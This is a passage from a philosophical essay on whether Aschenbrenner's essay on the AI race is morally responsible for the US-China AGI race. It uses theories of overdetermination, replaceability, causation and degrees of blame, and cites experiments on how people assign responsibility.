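Whether the race was overdetermined depends on how specifically it is described. The United States and China would have competed over AI with or without the essay. It was much less certain that, in November 2024, a commission would make a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI its first recommendation to Congress. The features of the race that people worry about fall between these two. A race of some kind may have been overdetermined even if its date, its intensity, or its focus on AGI rather than chips and customers was not.

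The obvious objection is that this counts far too many things as causes. Suppose a man eats dinner and then drinks poison, and the full stomach makes his death slower and more painful. That exact death would not have happened without the dinner, but nobody thinks the dinner killed him. The encyclopedia also has an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The February fire depended on the rain, yet it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused it. Similarly, if the race is defined in enough detail to include what people wrote about it, then every blog post about China in 2024 helped to cause it. If Aschenbrenner is guilty on those grounds, so is nearly everyone who took part in the debate, including his critics.

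The best reply is that details matter morally when somebody is worse off because of them. If both rocks hit the window together, the glass breaks in a different pattern than it would have from one rock, but the shopkeeper is no worse off. If Tom's load makes Robinson die a few minutes earlier, Robinson has a complaint, as even the critical *Individual contributions to collective harm* accepts. By this test, it doesn't matter that officials quoted Aschenbrenner rather than someone else, but it does matter if the race came a year sooner, because people then had a year less to learn how to control the systems. Extra hostility also matters because it makes agreements harder to reach. And a contest for AGI could be more dangerous than one for customers if each side believes that coming second would be permanent and skips safety checks to avoid it.

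The reply also gives a more careful wording of the charge. Common sense allows that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, the essay could have caused some of the haste without causing the race, and its author would then have to answer for the haste.

But harmful details can be extremely small. *Individual contributions to collective harm* imagines a woman, Mary, who drives a gas-guzzling car around the desert for fun. Her emissions might make a drought a tiny fraction of a degree hotter and a great many people very slightly thirstier, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make the drive wrong. An essay that policymakers passed around probably had a larger and more concentrated effect than Mary's drive, if it had any, but there is no record of how much it changed the timing of the race.

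### If I don't, someone else will

Replacement is different again, because the other cause starts only if the first person holds back. In the standard case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a scientist named George is offered a job in chemical weapons research. He thinks nobody should do such work, but he learns that another scientist will take the job if he turns it down.

George's defence is one of the main subjects of Glover's paper. Glover separates "if I don't do it, someone else will" from "one person changes nothing", the thought that keeps people from voting. A voter's ballot is one of millions, whereas George's research could make a large difference to the weapons. His choice to do it seems to make none because someone else would do it if he refused. Glover notes that anyone who works as a hired killer or runs a gas chamber could use the same defence, since somebody can always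 be found to take those jobs.

A common answer to "one person changes nothing" is that one's own act has some small chance of tipping the balance. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, shows why that answer fails in cases he calls pre-emption. In one such case, George is offered a job in weapons research that, by assumption, someone else is certain to take if he refuses. Taking the job does cross a threshold, because the research goes ahead if someone takes it. But there is no outcome in which George's refusal would have stopped the work, so the expected difference he makes is exactly zero, however terrible the weapons are.

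Real cases are rarely that certain. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures the difference a person makes in a job as what they do minus what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the difference the doctor makes is one life a week.

The same subtraction works for harm. Let H be the harm the essay did, R the harm a replacement would have done, and p the chance that there would have been a replacement. The expected difference the essay made is then H − pR. Suppose H is 100. If an identical replacement was certain to appear, the difference is 0. If it had only an 80% chance of appearing, the difference is 20, and if it had the same 80% chance but would have been half as harmful, the difference is 60. If a replacement was certain to appear but a year later, the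 essay is still responsible for whatever harm the extra year did.

Taking part in something harmful can also reduce the harm, if the replacement would have done more. In Williams's original story, George's rival would do the research with far more zeal, so George would slow the work down by taking the job. MacAskill, arguing separately that working for an immoral organisation isn't always immoral, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A defender of Aschenbrenner could similarly argue that the next author would have been just as hawkish but would have left out the chapters on security and on keeping AI under control. That is possible, but the defender would need to name an actual candidate, because anybody can look good compared with an imaginary replacement.

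People who favour this kind of reasoning have learned to use it carefully. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people misuse the argument to ignore the direct harm of a job. Replaceability shows that someone's true effect is smaller than it looks, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Venkatesh makes a similar point about carbon emissions. Where companies trade a fixed number of permits, someone who cuts their own emissions frees permits for others to use. But not all emissions need a permit, so saving a tonne probably still reduces the total, though by less than a tonne.

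### Was there another author?

Essays also differ from jobs in that two on the same subject can both be published and both have an effect, whereas a laboratory that has hired George doesn't hire his rival as well. But attention can be scarce. If people in Washington had attention for only one long essay on AGI that summer, Aschenbrenner's may have received attention that would otherwise have gone to another. If they had attention for several, the others were additions, and their existence does little to show that his was replaceable.

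The best-known candidate is Amodei's essay of October 2024. Since it did appear, the question is how much more effect it would have had if Aschenbrenner had written nothing. It is a strong replacement as a source for the general idea that democracies should get to powerful AI first, because it came from the head of a leading AI company, whose opinion might have carried more weight than that of a former OpenAI researcher. If the critics mean only that someone spread this idea in 2024, Aschenbrenner's essay may have made a difference of a few months.

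Amodei's essay is a poor replacement for the part about a national project, which he didn't propose. It appeared only weeks before the commission published its recommendation, so it had little time to have the same influence there. A defender would have to name someone else for that part, perhaps a commissioner who already knew the idea from Silicon Valley. Amodei's essay also may not have been entirely independent. The RAND draft behind it suggests a separate source, but people in AI had been arguing about *Situational Awareness* for months by the time he published. What others wrote afterwards doesn't show that somebody was bound to write it, because Aschenbrenner had already published when they wrote.

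Even if someone else would have written the same essay, it might have mattered that Aschenbrenner was the author. Glover thinks the most promising answer to George's defence is that taking the job has side effects. A respected scientist who works on chemical weapons makes the work more respectable to colleagues. One who refuses on principle may do a little to turn opinion against it, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are slight for most people, but Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, broke with the majority. Aschenbrenner did not have Russell's stature in 2024, but he had worked on controlling superintelligent AI. Hearing someone with that background say that America has to win may reassure readers who would have distrusted the same words from a defence contractor.

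Glover adds that someone who refuses the job can do something more useful instead, while the rival who takes it probably wouldn't have chosen their work for its usefulness. The replacement defence tends to leave this out. If another author had written Aschenbrenner's essay, Aschenbrenner would still have had the same talent for timing and the same contacts, and a fair comparison has to include whatever he would have written instead. He could have published the chapters on security without the one on China, or argued for an early agreement between the two governments.

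## Causes that were not needed, and how their share is measured

Two hundred people together killed the lawn Ben crossed, but it is hard to say which of their walks caused its death. The obvious test is to ask, for each walker, whether the grass would have lived if that person had kept to the path. It would have died anyway in every case, so by this test none of the walks was a cause.

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in claims for compensation. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2024) argues that the test is inadequate, though it still dominates philosophy, law and economics. Anyone who says that Aschenbrenner's essay caused nothing because the race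 was coming anyway is applying this test. Suppose 30 pieces of race rhetoric appeared and 20 would have been enough to produce some harmful policy. Under the but-for test, none of the 30 authors caused the policy, because the other 29 pieces would have been enough.

The same thing happened in a London siege described by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. Three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who had aimed a gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any one of which could have killed him. He would still have died if any one of the three bullets had missed, so by the but-for test no marksman killed him.

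The UK Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), a case about businesses that had claimed on their insurance for losses in the Covid-19 pandemic. The court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, and thought it absurd to conclude that no individual's push caused the loss of the bus.

### Part of a set that was enough

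The usual solution is to find a group of causes that was enough to produce the harm and ask whether that group would still have been enough without the act, rather than whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a version of this in 1965. He thought a cause is at least an INUS condition, meaning an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient for the effect. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, explains the letters with two imagined routes to the rise of populist parties. Populism grows if the economy stagnates and the government cuts welfare, or if people fear other cultures and migration has risen. Stagnation alone is insufficient, but it is a necessary part of the first route because welfare cuts alone wouldn't be enough either. The first route is sufficient but unnecessary,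 since populism could have grown by the second.

For harms like the dead lawn, whether an act counts as a cause depends on how one groups the acts. If all two hundred walks go into one set, removing any one of them still leaves enough to kill the grass, so none is an INUS condition. Tiefensee points out that an overdetermined harm would then have no causes, which she finds utterly implausible. So she divides the set into smaller, overlapping ones, each just large enough to kill the grass. Ben and any fifty other walkers make one such set. Without Ben, the other fifty are not enough, so his walk is a cause, and so is everybody else's.

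The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition caused an outcome if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set (NESS) of conditions that existed beforehand. Mackie's idea suited general claims about what leads to what, but Wright's test concerns a single event, so every condition in the set must actually have been present. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work the most successful and influential recent work on the subject.

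The 30 race texts all pass Wright's test. Any one of them, together with 19 of the others, makes a set of exactly 20, and there are about 20 million such sets for each text. By this test, then, a contribution to a surplus can be a cause. But a forgotten blog post that shifted opinion very slightly in June 2024 would pass as easily as a famous essay. A text that no one in power read or heard about isn't an element of any sufficient set, so Aschenbrenner's critics still have to show that his essay reached the people who mattered and added something to what moved them.

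### The rock that arrived too late

Wright's test seems to let in too much in another way. Barry and Øverland object that it counts the second rock as a cause, even though the window was already broken when that rock flew through it. The rock was on target and hard enough to break the glass. Those conditions seem to form a sufficient set, and the throw is a necessary part of it. Barry and Øverland find any account of contribution with this result implausible. They suspect that some legal theorists like the test because many legal systems make people pay only for harm they helped to cause, and nobody wants careless people to escape on a technicality. They think it would be more honest to change the rule about who pays.

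Halpern discusses Wright's answer through a murder. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright replied that the poison doesn't pass the test, even though poisoned tea and a person who drinks it seem to be enough for a death. He said that set is incomplete because poison causes a death only if the victim is still alive when it takes effect, and Pamela wasn't.

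Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial but doesn't see how the test can include it. Once Pamela drank the poisoned tea, she was going to die whether or not she was alive when the poison took effect, so the shorter list was already sufficient. If it wasn't, it is hard to know where to stop, since the list might also need to include that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern complains that nobody has defined "sufficient", the word the test depends on. One could say that a list is sufficient only if the conditions on it bring the outcome about by a process that runs to the end. That gives the right answer for Pamela, but it uses the notion of bringing something about, which the test was supposed to explain.

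Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, try to avoid this by starting from an explicit model. First they list the relevant facts as variables and say which values each can take. For a forest fire, the variables might be lightning, an arsonist's match and the fire, each of which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then they write an equation for whatever depends on something else. If either spark is enough to start a fire, the equation is

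fire = max(lightning, match).

In a simple model of a fire, a match and a lightning strike each have the value 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. The fire's value is the maximum of the two if either is enough to start it, or the minimum if the wood is so wet that it takes both. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set the match to 0 and leave the rest of the model unchanged. When either spark is enough and lightning has struck, the fire still burns, so the match fails the but-for test.

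The theory also allows other facts to be changed when testing whether something is a cause. If there had been no lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause. The lightning counts as one for the same reason. In this theory, a cause is something the outcome depends on under some allowed change of circumstances, even if the outcome didn't depend on it in the actual circumstances.

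In an example from Halpern and Pearl, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the test for a cause allowed any change to the other facts, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that the supposed cause still produce the outcome when the steps between them are returned to what actually happened. Billy's throw fails this test because his rock never hit the bottle, so if Suzy doesn't throw and that fact is kept, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw passes because her rock did hit the bottle, so the bottle still breaks if Billy doesn't throw.

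This works only if the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hit. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, both children count as causes. Halpern accepts this because he thinks people who disagree about causes usually disagree about how to describe the case, and that it helps to make that disagreement explicit.

A more detailed model helps with the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. In a crude model, Silicon Valley talk and Aschenbrenner's essay were each enough to produce the proposal, so both count as causes. A better model would add a variable for whether any commissioner took the idea from the essay. If none did, the essay was not a cause, just as Billy's rock was not. Halpern compares this kind of variable to the side on which a bullet entered a body, which can show in court whose shot was fatal.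 An odd phrase or mistaken figure that appeared first in the essay and later in a commissioner's notes would be similar evidence, but nobody has produced any.

Other choices in the model can also decide whether something counts as a cause. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 units are enough to do the damage. The first discharge is clearly a cause. Whether the second is depends on what the first defendant could have done. If he could only have released all 15 units or none, the second discharge would never have mattered. If he could have released 4, the damage would have depended on the second discharge. It seems odd that whether one person helped to cause a harm should depend on the options another person had. Something similar might be true of an essay that appeared shortly before a much bigger shock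 such as DeepSeek's R1. If the shock was enough by itself and could only have come at full strength or not at all, an essay that was not enough alone would not be a cause. If the shock could have been milder, the essay might be.

These models have a worse problem when they are used to settle questions of blame. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The equations are the same as for the forest fire, so the basic definition makes the antidote a cause of survival, which seems wrong. To avoid this, Halpern ranks possible situations by how normal they are and ignores any that are less normal than what actually happened. Poisoning people is abnormal, so he ignores the situation in which the antidote matters. But on his account, a situation's normality depends partly on whether people in it behave morally. If a critic has to decide that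 publishing race rhetoric is wrong before deciding whether it was a cause, the causal verdict can't then support the moral one. Halpern also concedes that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking.

The theory isn't finished, either. Chockler (2016) mentions in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that Halpern had recently changed the definition of a cause. But when there are simply more contributions than needed and none arrives late, every contribution was a cause under both the version given here and Wright's test.

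### Counting the changes

A vote of 11 to 0 and a vote of 6 to 5 both elect the same candidate, but a single voter seems to matter more in the close one. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this thought into a number. They count the fewest other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act, and call that number k. The act's degree of responsibility is then

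1/(k + 1).

In the 6–5 vote, any of the six could have reversed the result without anyone else switching, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others have to switch, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, each would score 1/501. Something that wasn't a cause scores 0.

With the 30 equally influential race texts and a threshold of 20, ten others would have to be removed before the outcome depended on any given text, so each scores 1/11, or about 0.09. With 21 texts, each would score 1/2, and with exactly 20, each would score 1. The score measures how close the outcome came to depending on a text, and it drops quickly as the number of texts above the threshold grows.

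An essay that policymakers passed around can get the same score as an ordinary opinion piece, even though most people would say it had more influence. Suppose, for illustration, that the essay counted for as much as five ordinary texts, that there were 20 ordinary texts besides it, and that the threshold was 15. The total is 25, ten more than needed. The outcome depends on the essay once six ordinary texts are removed, because the remaining 14 fall short without it, so the essay scores 1/7. The outcome depends on an ordinary text when the total is exactly 15, and the fewest changes that bring it there are removing the essay and five other ordinary texts. That is also six changes, so the ordinary text scores 1/7 as well.

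An essay with five times the influence of a blog post gets the same score, because removing either one counts as a single change. There is some evidence that people don't count changes this way. In an experiment in *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes* (Gerstenberg, 2009), people thought that a situation with several small changes was closer to reality than one with a single big change.

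Chockler and Halpern suggest a weighted version for such cases. It divides the act's own weight by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other things that would have to change. The essay scores 5/(5 + 6), or 5/11. For an ordinary text, ten units of other weight would have to disappear, so it scores 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11. The essay's score is five times that of an ordinary text, which fits the assumption about influence.

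But weights can't distinguish between contributors who were all needed, however unequal their contributions. Chockler and Halpern introduce weights with an example in which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses, and they want the first person to be more responsible. Yet their formula gives both people a score of 1, with or without weights, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away.

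Halpern calls the original measure "admittedly a naive definition" and lists several alternatives. One halves the score for each extra change, which gives each of the 30 texts 1/1,024 instead of 1/11. Tiefensee suggests instead that people are more responsible if their acts belong to more of the sets of acts that were just sufficient, or to smaller ones. In the example with the influential essay, there are 200,260 such sets. The essay is in 92% of them and each ordinary text is in 52%, so the essay also ranks higher by this method, though by less than five to one.

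A defender who says the essay's share of the responsibility was tiny is relying on one of these methods, probably without having chosen it. Calculating the figures also requires counting the texts, weighing them and locating the threshold, which nobody can do for the actual race.

The defender's argument that somebody else would have written the essay doesn't bring its score down to 0 if the essay was the actual cause, as Suzy's rock was of the broken window. Suzy's throw scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows a situation in which Billy throws and misses. If an essay persuaded Washington a few months before another one would have done so, it also scores 1 or 1/2, far more than the 1/11 it would get as one of 30 equal texts.

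### What the author could have expected

The degree of responsibility depends on facts that the person may not have known at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second number, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should expect given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet.

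An author about to publish an essay on the AI race is in a similar position, with more possibilities to consider. Suppose the author thinks there is a 10% chance that the essay will be decisive for some harmful policy and a 30% chance that it will be part of a surplus of four, meaning that four other texts would have to disappear before the policy depended on it. The remaining 60% is the chance that it will cause nothing. The scores in the three cases are 1, 1/5 and 0, so the degree of blame is

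(0.1 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.16.

Most of this figure comes from the 10% chance of being decisive. If the author had ruled that out and moved the 10% to the last case, the figure would have been 0.06.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used. If an author sincerely believes that nobody important will read the essay, the degree of blame by the author's own probabilities is close to 0, however foolish the belief. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. By the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0, but a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have checked the medical literature, which described the danger. An essay's author can likewise be judged by what someone who knew the subject and the audience should have believed. If that person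 should have given a 30% chance to the essay being decisive, 30% to the surplus case and 40% to no effect, the degree of blame would be 0.36.

The measured share also changes once the outcome is known. Chockler and Halpern consider a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Beforehand, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will make the difference. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying was responsible rises to one in three. If an essay had raised the chance of a harmful proposal from 20% to 30%, its author's share would rise in the same way once the proposal appeared, although the author had done nothing more. What the author should have known beforehand seems a fairer basis for judging the decision to publish, while the later figure is more suitable for deciding who should help repair the damage.

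Even with the right probabilities, 0.16 doesn't measure moral blame. It leaves out how bad the outcome was, so a broken bottle and a war could get the same figure. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and alternatives on purpose, so an author who publishes to warn the public and one who publishes to attract investors could both get 0.16. They say that President Truman was plainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

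The degree of responsibility also leaves out justification. In the London siege, each marksman's degree is 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire before his shot became decisive. The inquest still ruled that all three had fired lawfully, to defend themselves or others. The barrister's degree is 1, because none of them would have fired if he hadn't aimed at them. If Aschenbrenner was right that the world is safer with America clearly ahead, he might have had a similar justification, whatever his degree of responsibility. The calculation also doesn't show whether a cause that made no difference can deserve blame at all.

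### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six winning voters in the 6–5 election, 11/6 for the eleven voters in the 11–0 election, and 30/11 for the 30 equal texts. People who say "I was only one of thousands" seem to assume instead that a fixed amount of blame is divided among everyone involved, so that each share shrinks as more people take part.

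Other measures do add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern mention one of them, the Shapley value from game theory, as a possible refinement. Imagine that the texts appear in every possible order, and give each text the fraction of orders in which it is the one that takes the total to the threshold. The influential essay does this when between 10 and 14 of the 20 ordinary texts come before it, which is 5 of its 21 possible positions. The ordinary texts divide the remaining 16/21 equally. A simpler method is to divide responsibility by weight. The results for the essay and the 20 ordinary texts are quite different:

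| Measure | Essay | Each ordinary text | All 21 texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Degree of responsibility, weighted | 0.45 | 0.09 | 2.27 |
| Shapley value | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Share of total weight | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

The best-known attack on dividing things up this way is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place at the lift. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, joining the four earns you 25 and going elsewhere earns you ten, so by that measure you should join. But then the ten people die, and the hundred would have been saved without you.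 Parfit concludes that it is a mistake to choose by one's share of the total.

His argument is about what to do, which isn't always the same question as how much blame someone deserves afterwards. It is also awkward for Aschenbrenner's critics, because in this example it replaces the share with the difference one's choice makes. But it does rule out a common calculation. Barry and Øverland criticise the philosopher John Nolt for dividing the total harm from American carbon emissions by the number of Americans and concluding that the average American is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. The total might be the same whatever any one American did. Dividing the harm of an arms race by the number of people who called for it would likewise prove little about any of them.

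Michael Zimmerman's "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) also rejects the idea that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. Lagnado and colleagues report that he argues several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together, meaning that no one's responsibility is reduced because others share it. The law often treats responsibility this way. Courts don't shorten a murderer's sentence just because there were accomplices.

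Some philosophers do think the size of a contribution matters. In "Partial Liability" (2017), Alex Kaiserman argues that a wrongdoer should have to pay for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to it. Sara Bernstein argues in "Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility" (2017) that the leading theories of causation don't capture the causal differences that matter morally. If she is right, it would be a mistake to expect any column of the table to give the right amount of blame.

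Kaiserman and Zimmerman can both be right, because compensation and blame are different things. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together, its owner should get $100, and it makes sense to ask how much each of them should pay. Under a common rule in American law, the owner can collect all of it from Suzy if Billy has no money. But there is no fixed amount of blame to divide, so Suzy's blame isn't halved if Billy turns out to have thrown as well.

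Treating blame as a fixed sum to be divided would also reward recruiting. Suppose an author writes a harmful text and then persuades 29 friends to publish texts just like it. The author's blame for the harm would fall to a thirtieth of what it was, unless the recruiting brought some extra blame of its own. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a milder form of the same problem, because each addition to a surplus lowers everybody's score. They remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure, and that name would be clearer, because a low score means that the outcome was far from depending on the text. Concluding that the author deserves little blame requires a further argument.

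### How people assign responsibility

The structural measure describes people's judgments fairly well. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, asked 69 people to play a game in which they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Each played ten rounds in a team with three computer players. After each round, participants saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Each participant played under one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if its errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player was wrong by more than 2. Under the third, it won if at least one player got the exact answer.

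Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three possible patterns. People might match responsibility to the size of a player's error or success. They might apply the but-for test, giving full responsibility to anyone who could have changed the result and none to the rest. Or they might follow Chockler and Halpern's formula. Suppose the team loses if anyone is wrong by more than 2, and the players are wrong by 4, 1, 2 and 3. Two players have failed, so neither could have saved the round alone. The but-for test gives everybody 0, while Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 5 out of 10 to each of the two who failed.

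The structural pattern fitted best, with a median correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, against 0.46 for the but-for pattern and 0.42 for matching. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, matching was best for the other 17, and the but-for pattern was best for none. So when two players had both spoiled a round, people generally didn't excuse either one because of the other. But they blamed a player who was wrong by 4 more than one who was wrong by 3, even when either mistake was enough to lose the round. This supports some kind of weighting, and suggests that people would hold an influential essay more responsible than a minor one in the same surplus of causes.

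Lagnado and colleagues describe a later experiment that is evidence against another possible explanation of the results, that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility among whoever failed. A team of four could win only if C and D both succeeded, along with at least one of A and B. When A failed, people blamed A more if C had succeeded than if B had, although three players failed in both cases. C's success brought the team closer to a situation where A's performance would decide the result, whereas B's success meant that the team no longer needed A.

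Their own experiment, with 40 people recruited online, found that participants also cared how important a player had seemed before anyone acted, which the formula leaves out. Participants sometimes held a player whose success the team needed more responsible for a loss than a player who had been one of several possible winners, even when the formula gave the opposite result. When players had seemed equally important beforehand, participants gave more responsibility to the one who turned out to be decisive. An author whom others could easily have replaced would therefore probably get less blame than the only credible messenger, which is partly why the argument about Aschenbrenner's background matters.

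Miscounting triangles isn't morally wrong, and all the players wanted the same thing. When intentions can differ, people take them into account. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), players in teams of three each chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their chances of a high number, and the team won if its total passed a threshold. The choice of die showed how much a player was trying to contribute, and the roll showed how much the player actually contributed. Both affected how responsible people thought a player was, but more participants relied on the choice than on the roll. If people judged an essay the same way, learning that it had failed to inflame a rivalry would do little to reduce the blame on an author who meant it to.

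In "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied the people making a choice rather than those judging it. Some participants decided alone whether to take money in return for the death of a mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A member who expected somebody else to take it could reason that refusing would save no mice. A significantly larger share of people agreed to the killing in groups than alone. In a second experiment, participants who thought their choice more likely to be decisive were less willing to agree. If authors are like these participants, those who believe that a race is coming anyway will be more willing to publish something that could contribute to it, even if they are wrong about that.

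## Whether an act that made no difference can carry blame

Someone in a group of eight who took the money because another member was bound to take it may have been right that the mice would die anyway. Whether that person also escapes blame for the deaths depends on line 2 of the defence, the no-difference principle, under which an act that makes no difference to a harm carries no blame for it. The principle sounds reasonable when the harm is a worn lawn but outrageous when it is a murder.

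### The case for the principle

Frank Jackson states the main idea behind it in "Which Effects?" (1997), in a line Barry and Øverland quote: "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". On this view, we judge an act by comparing what happens if the person does it with what happens if they don't. In Robinson II, the island floods and Robinson drowns with or without Tom's load, so Tom gets rid of his waste and leaves nobody worse off. If conduct is wrong because it makes people worse off, or at least risks doing so, it is hard to say what is wrong with Tom's.

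Most people disapprove of Tom anyway. Barry and Øverland don't share Jackson's view, but they call it powerful and suggest two ways a supporter could explain the disapproval. One is that we associate dumping waste with the damage it usually does, even in the rare case where it does none. The other is that hardly anyone in real life can be sure that their own load won't matter. Neither explanation implies that Tom does wrong when he knows that his load won't matter.

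In "Ability and Responsibility" (1978), Peter van Inwagen argued that people are responsible for a result only if they could have prevented it. Fischer and Ravizza, in *The Inevitable* (1992), treat him as a leading proponent of the traditional view that responsibility requires alternatives. Fischer's reply to him in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* (1998) includes one of his examples. A man has to take serum upriver to a village with plague, but he gets drunk and misses the boat. Soon after leaving, the boat hits a rock and sinks, and hundreds of villagers die. We can blame the man for getting drunk when so much depended on him, but van Inwagen thinks he isn't responsible for the deaths, and Fischer agrees. The obvious explanation is that the villagers would have died even if he had caught the boat.

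Under Jackson's idea, Aschenbrenner would have done nothing wrong as far as the race is concerned. Under van Inwagen's, publishing could have been wrong, but Aschenbrenner still wouldn't be responsible for the race. Line 2 is closer to van Inwagen's idea.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's "It's Not My Fault" (2005) applies this kind of reasoning to climate change. According to Barry and Øverland, he explored Jackson's view sympathetically without endorsing it. Tiefensee cites him for the position that a driver has no moral reason to give up pleasure drives, although governments may have a duty to change what drivers do. In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) explain why this position is hard to avoid for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. People who cut their emissions together can achieve a great deal, but a person who does it alone makes a sacrifice that achieves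 nothing. A defender of the essay could similarly say that an arms race is a matter for governments, and that no single author had a reason to keep quiet.

### Two assassins and no murderer

Fischer tests van Inwagen's principle on two assassins, Sam and Jack, who shoot the mayor at the same moment. Each shot is enough to kill. Neither man knows that the other exists, and neither could have stopped the other, so neither could have prevented the mayor's death. By van Inwagen's principle, neither is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, which means nobody is, although both men shot the mayor on purpose. Fischer finds this highly implausible. He thinks both are fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible.

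The usual reply is that we can blame both men for what they tried to do. *What We Together Do*, a rough draft by Parfit (1988), develops this reply furthest. In his view, killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, and neither shot did. But he distinguishes objective wrongness, which depends on all the relevant facts, from subjective wrongness, which depends on what the person has reason to believe. If neither assassin knows about the other, both shots are subjectively but not objectively wrong, and blame depends on subjective wrongness.

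Parfit also contrasts two views of blame. On the "Causal View", blame depends partly on how much harm a person did. On the "Kantian View", which he prefers, it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do, so each assassin is as guilty as a successful murderer. Someone who has left a baby in the bath and runs back upstairs may feel that they don't yet know how badly they have acted. Parfit thinks we should try to change such feelings, because only luck decides whether the baby is all right.

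This reply saves the no-difference principle, but in a way that the essay's defenders should not welcome. On the Kantian View, nobody gets extra blame for the harm itself, even if their act made all the difference. So line 2 is true, but line 1 no longer matters. Critics could concede that the race would have gone the same way without the essay and turn to what Aschenbrenner intended and had reason to expect.

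The reply also doesn't help much when nobody means any harm. The people around Robinson's lake only want to clear their gardens. Suppose all 51 know that 40 loads are enough and that the others are going to shovel. Each can truthfully say that they weren't trying to drown Robinson and couldn't have saved him by staying at home. Most people who write about beating China are more like these 51 than like Sam and Jack.

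### Blaming the group and none of its members

A supporter of the principle can say that the group drowned Robinson, so the group is to blame, even though no member is. Parfit agrees that people can act wrongly together when none of them does individually, just as they can be strong together when each is weak. But he means objective wrongness, and he thinks only individuals can deserve blame, so a group of blameless people is blameless too.

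Tiefensee objects that drivers aren't a group in the sense this answer needs. They have no shared plan or organisation, and it is unclear how to hold a mere collection of people responsible. The same goes for people who have written or spoken about an AI race, including company bosses, senators, think-tank staff and at least one former OpenAI researcher. Blaming governments seems more promising to her, but she says that a law penalising driving is hard to justify if no individual drive is wrong, and that each country can say its own laws won't stop climate change.

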